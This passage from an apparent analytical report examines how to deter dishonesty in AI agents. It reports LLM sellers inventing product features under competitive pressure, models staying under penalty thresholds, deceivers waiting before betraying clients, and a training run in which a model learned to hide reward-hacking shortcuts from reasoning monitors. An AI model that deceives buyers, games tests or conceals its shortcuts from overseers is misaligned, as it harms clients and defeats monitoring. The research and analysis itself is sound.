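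Telling the sellers to list only features the product had did little to keep them honest. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false. The researchers tried six wordings of the instruction, and only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and penalties made a large difference. It did so only for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, and 48% and 43% of the features they added, respectively, were still false.

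These rates are partly due to conflicting instructions. One version of the competitive pressure told the seller that its "ONLY objective" was to beat competitors, and the other told it to "Ignore generic disclaimers". The experiment shows that a stronger instruction to win overrides an instruction to be honest, and an operator could easily put both in the same prompt.

The marketplace's only information is complaints, which come from some misled buyers and, by mistake, a few satisfied ones. The researchers' penalty, CARP, has two parts.

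1. The marketplace ignores complaints up to a threshold, set half as high again as the rate that honest sellers get by mistake. In the simulation these rates are 7.5% and 5%.
2. Above the threshold, each complaint lowers the seller's rating, and it does so more for sellers with good ratings. The penalty is 4.6 times as severe at the top of the scale as at the bottom, because the researchers assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less when misled.

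CARP protects buyers even from a seller that keeps lying, because a lower rating means the seller gets fewer buyers. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, but lost 11% without its threshold and 4% to 9% under four other penalty rules. CARP also did best for all four models on a measure that combines harm to buyers with damage to honest sellers.

#### What made the sellers more honest

Yang and colleagues compared sellers that faced the penalty with sellers that didn't, giving both the same neutral prompt to reflect on their work. The penalty alone cut sales but made almost no difference to the sellers' false claims.

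The sellers changed only when the researchers added SPARC, a short note that appears after a seller's rating has fallen. It tells the seller that its last listing change is hurting it and should be reversed. Sellers with no memory of the episode became honest, then started lying again once their rating recovered. When the note stayed in place for the rest of the run, false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Explaining in every round how false claims, ratings and sales are linked worked much less well, leaving about half of the added features false, compared with 6% to 31% with the note.

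This fits poorly with the theory of repeated games, which assumes that an agent connects a penalty with its cause. These sellers could see their ratings and sales but still needed someone to point out the connection.

Yang and colleagues interpret the result as self-interested honesty rather than obedience, because sellers who could lie without losing sales kept lying. But those sellers never received the note, which contains an instruction to undo the last change, though nothing about honesty. No group received the note without the penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing sales from the effect of the instruction.

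A marketplace also can't usually add text to a seller's prompt, so it would depend on operators to install the note. They have a reason to do so if false claims really reduce their sales. The comparison of penalty rules doesn't show how well CARP works without the note, because every seller in it had one.

#### How solid is the noise floor?

The threshold spares honest sellers only if the marketplace knows how many complaints they get by mistake. Three things could upset this.

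Small sellers have erratic complaint rates. An honest seller with 20 sales and a 5% chance of a mistaken complaint on each has a 26% chance of two or more complaints, enough to exceed the 7.5% threshold. With 200 sales, the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 4%. A marketplace would have to wait for enough sales before applying the penalty, which gives new sellers time to lie.

Honest sellers also differ in how many mistaken complaints they receive. If 10% of an honest shoe seller's buyers complain by mistake because sizes vary, that seller will usually be over a 7.5% threshold. The marketplace would need a separate threshold for each kind of product.

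The most serious problem is estimating the 5% complaint rate for honest sellers. Yang and colleagues propose using the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. Their results suggest that this might not be true, at least before the penalty takes effect. Suppose 60% of misled buyers complain, and the best sellers mislead 20% of their buyers. Those sellers get complaints from 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16% of buyers. The marketplace takes 16% as the honest rate and sets the threshold at 24%, which lets a seller mislead about 35% of its buyers without penalty. If sellers move up to that limit and the marketplace estimates the rate again, the limit rises to 56%. With the correct rate of 5%, the limit would have been only 4.5%. The marketplace could prevent this error by having people buy and check a modest number of products, but that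 would be a form of auditing.

The extra severity for trusted sellers also depends on an assumption about how quickly scrutiny declines with reputation, which the researchers chose rather than measured. The simulation generated complaints from the same formula they had used to design the penalty, so CARP has not yet been tested in a market that works differently.

Sellers might also try to stay just below the threshold. When the researchers told models to do this, the models misjudged it, invented 47% to 77% of the features they added, and lost their ratings. A seller that calculated perfectly would mislead only about 2% of buyers, or 9% if three in ten misled buyers complained. A more capable cheat therefore does less damage here than a clumsy one, because it can't mislead many buyers and stay under the threshold. This protection disappears when misled buyers complain hardly more often than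 satisfied ones.

### Starting small and capping exposure

These penalties don't deter an agent that would gain more from a single betrayal than it stands to lose, but the client can keep that gain small. In the running example at δ = 0.99, a known opportunist betrays one-time clients only for a gain above 66, so those clients can rely on its self-interest as long as no opportunity is worth more than that.

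The cap has to cover the total that the agent, and any copies that might act with it, could take at once. An agent with the passwords to 20 accounts worth 50 each can take 1,000 in one night, although no single account exceeds the cap. The client can lose far more than the agent gains, so the client should limit its own possible loss separately.

A cap also restricts honest agents, which can't do the work above it or have to wait for someone to approve each step. Caps are most useful where large tasks split easily into small ones. For example, an agent can pay a hundred invoices under a hundred separate permissions, but the job of running a company's whole payment system can't be divided that way.

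Starting small means limiting the stakes at first and raising the limit with experience. An agent that cheats then gains less by returning under a new name, because the low limit applies again. Starting small also exposes impatient deceivers while little is at stake, as in the model by Atakan and colleagues.

How fast the cap rises matters as much as where it starts. The deceiver described earlier, with δ = 0.99 and 200 to gain from betrayal, waited when its access grew by 1% a night. If access grows by less than about 0.5% a night, it betrays the client at once for 200 instead of later for more. A deceiver with δ = 0.999 and 2,000 to gain keeps waiting unless growth is below about 0.05% a night. An honest agent's access takes 139 nights to double at 0.5% a night and almost four years at 0.05%.

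A permanent cap restrains any agent that values its ordinary work, even a very patient one. Gradual trust exposes agents that can't wait, but each increase in trust brings a patient deceiver closer to its goal. If an agent wants only one large success, gradual trust won't stop it, and a cap will stop it only by ruling that success out.

### Testing as a complement to repetition

Testing an agent before granting it access gives the client evidence about whether it is an opportunist, and the threat of lost work deters an opportunist from misbehaving. The stronger either one is, the less the client needs from the other.

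Suppose committed agents pass a test 90% of the time and opportunists pass it 10% of the time. If clients start out 5% sure that an agent is committed, a pass raises this to 32% and lowers the upper bound on the expected number of nights of distrust from 41 to about 16. A committed agent then earns trust sooner, and clients spend less time restricting its good work. The test helps only if it measures something an opportunist can't fake just for the test.

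Testing also helps when both sides know which round is the last. Without it, a known opportunist has no reason to be careful in the last round, so the client won't trust it then. The agent therefore has no future trust to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out trust in every earlier round. If the client audits the last round and holds a large enough bond, the agent has a reason to be careful in that round too, so this argument against trusting it in earlier rounds no longer applies.

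But a client that trusts its agent is tempted to stop testing it. Suppose that in the delegation game, for 0.3, the client can inspect the agent's instructions and code before each night's work and learn for certain whether the agent will work carefully. Consider a single night.

1. If the client thinks careful work has probability x, trusting without inspecting brings it 3x.
2. Inspecting brings 3x + (1 − x) − 0.3, because the client limits access when the inspection fails.
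3. Inspection is therefore worthwhile only if 1 − x is above 0.3. A client that is more than 70% sure of the agent doesn't bother.
4. An agent that expects no inspection cuts corners. In equilibrium it does so 30% of the time, the client inspects half the time, and the client averages 3 × 0.7 = 2.1.

If the client could commit to inspecting every time, the agent would always work carefully and the client would average 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. The inspections would be worth paying for even though they would never find anything. A client can commit by paying an inspector in advance or by using a marketplace that requires inspections. A careful agent loses nothing under this arrangement, since it gets 2 either way.

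### When a penalty spoils the signal

Under any arrangement that penalizes bad signals, an agent can either behave better or find a way to cheat without producing them. With a bond of 3.33, cutting corners brings no net gain at q = 0.6. If the agent learns to disguise careless work so that q rises to 0.8, it gains 1 − 0.1 × 3.33 = 0.67 each time it does so, and the client sees fewer bad results than it would without the disguise.

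Google saw something similar while training a model. Developers can often read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and this reasoning sometimes shows that the model is about to take a shortcut, such as satisfying a test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

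During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these features track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving.

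In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although Google analyzed only a small run that was not part of any production model.

Unlike training, a client's penalty for poor results doesn't change a model's weights, but clients can still select for agents that hide shortcuts. If they drop every agent whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, the remaining agents will include those that take shortcuts without mentioning them, and developers who want to keep customers will build more agents like these.

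Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A client can follow the same principle by penalizing only audited conduct and using the agent's written reasoning only to decide what to audit. This weakens deterrence somewhat, because an agent that admits to a shortcut in its reasoning faces a penalty only if the audit confirms it. And if the agent can work out that its reasoning leads to audits, it still has some reason to leave things out.
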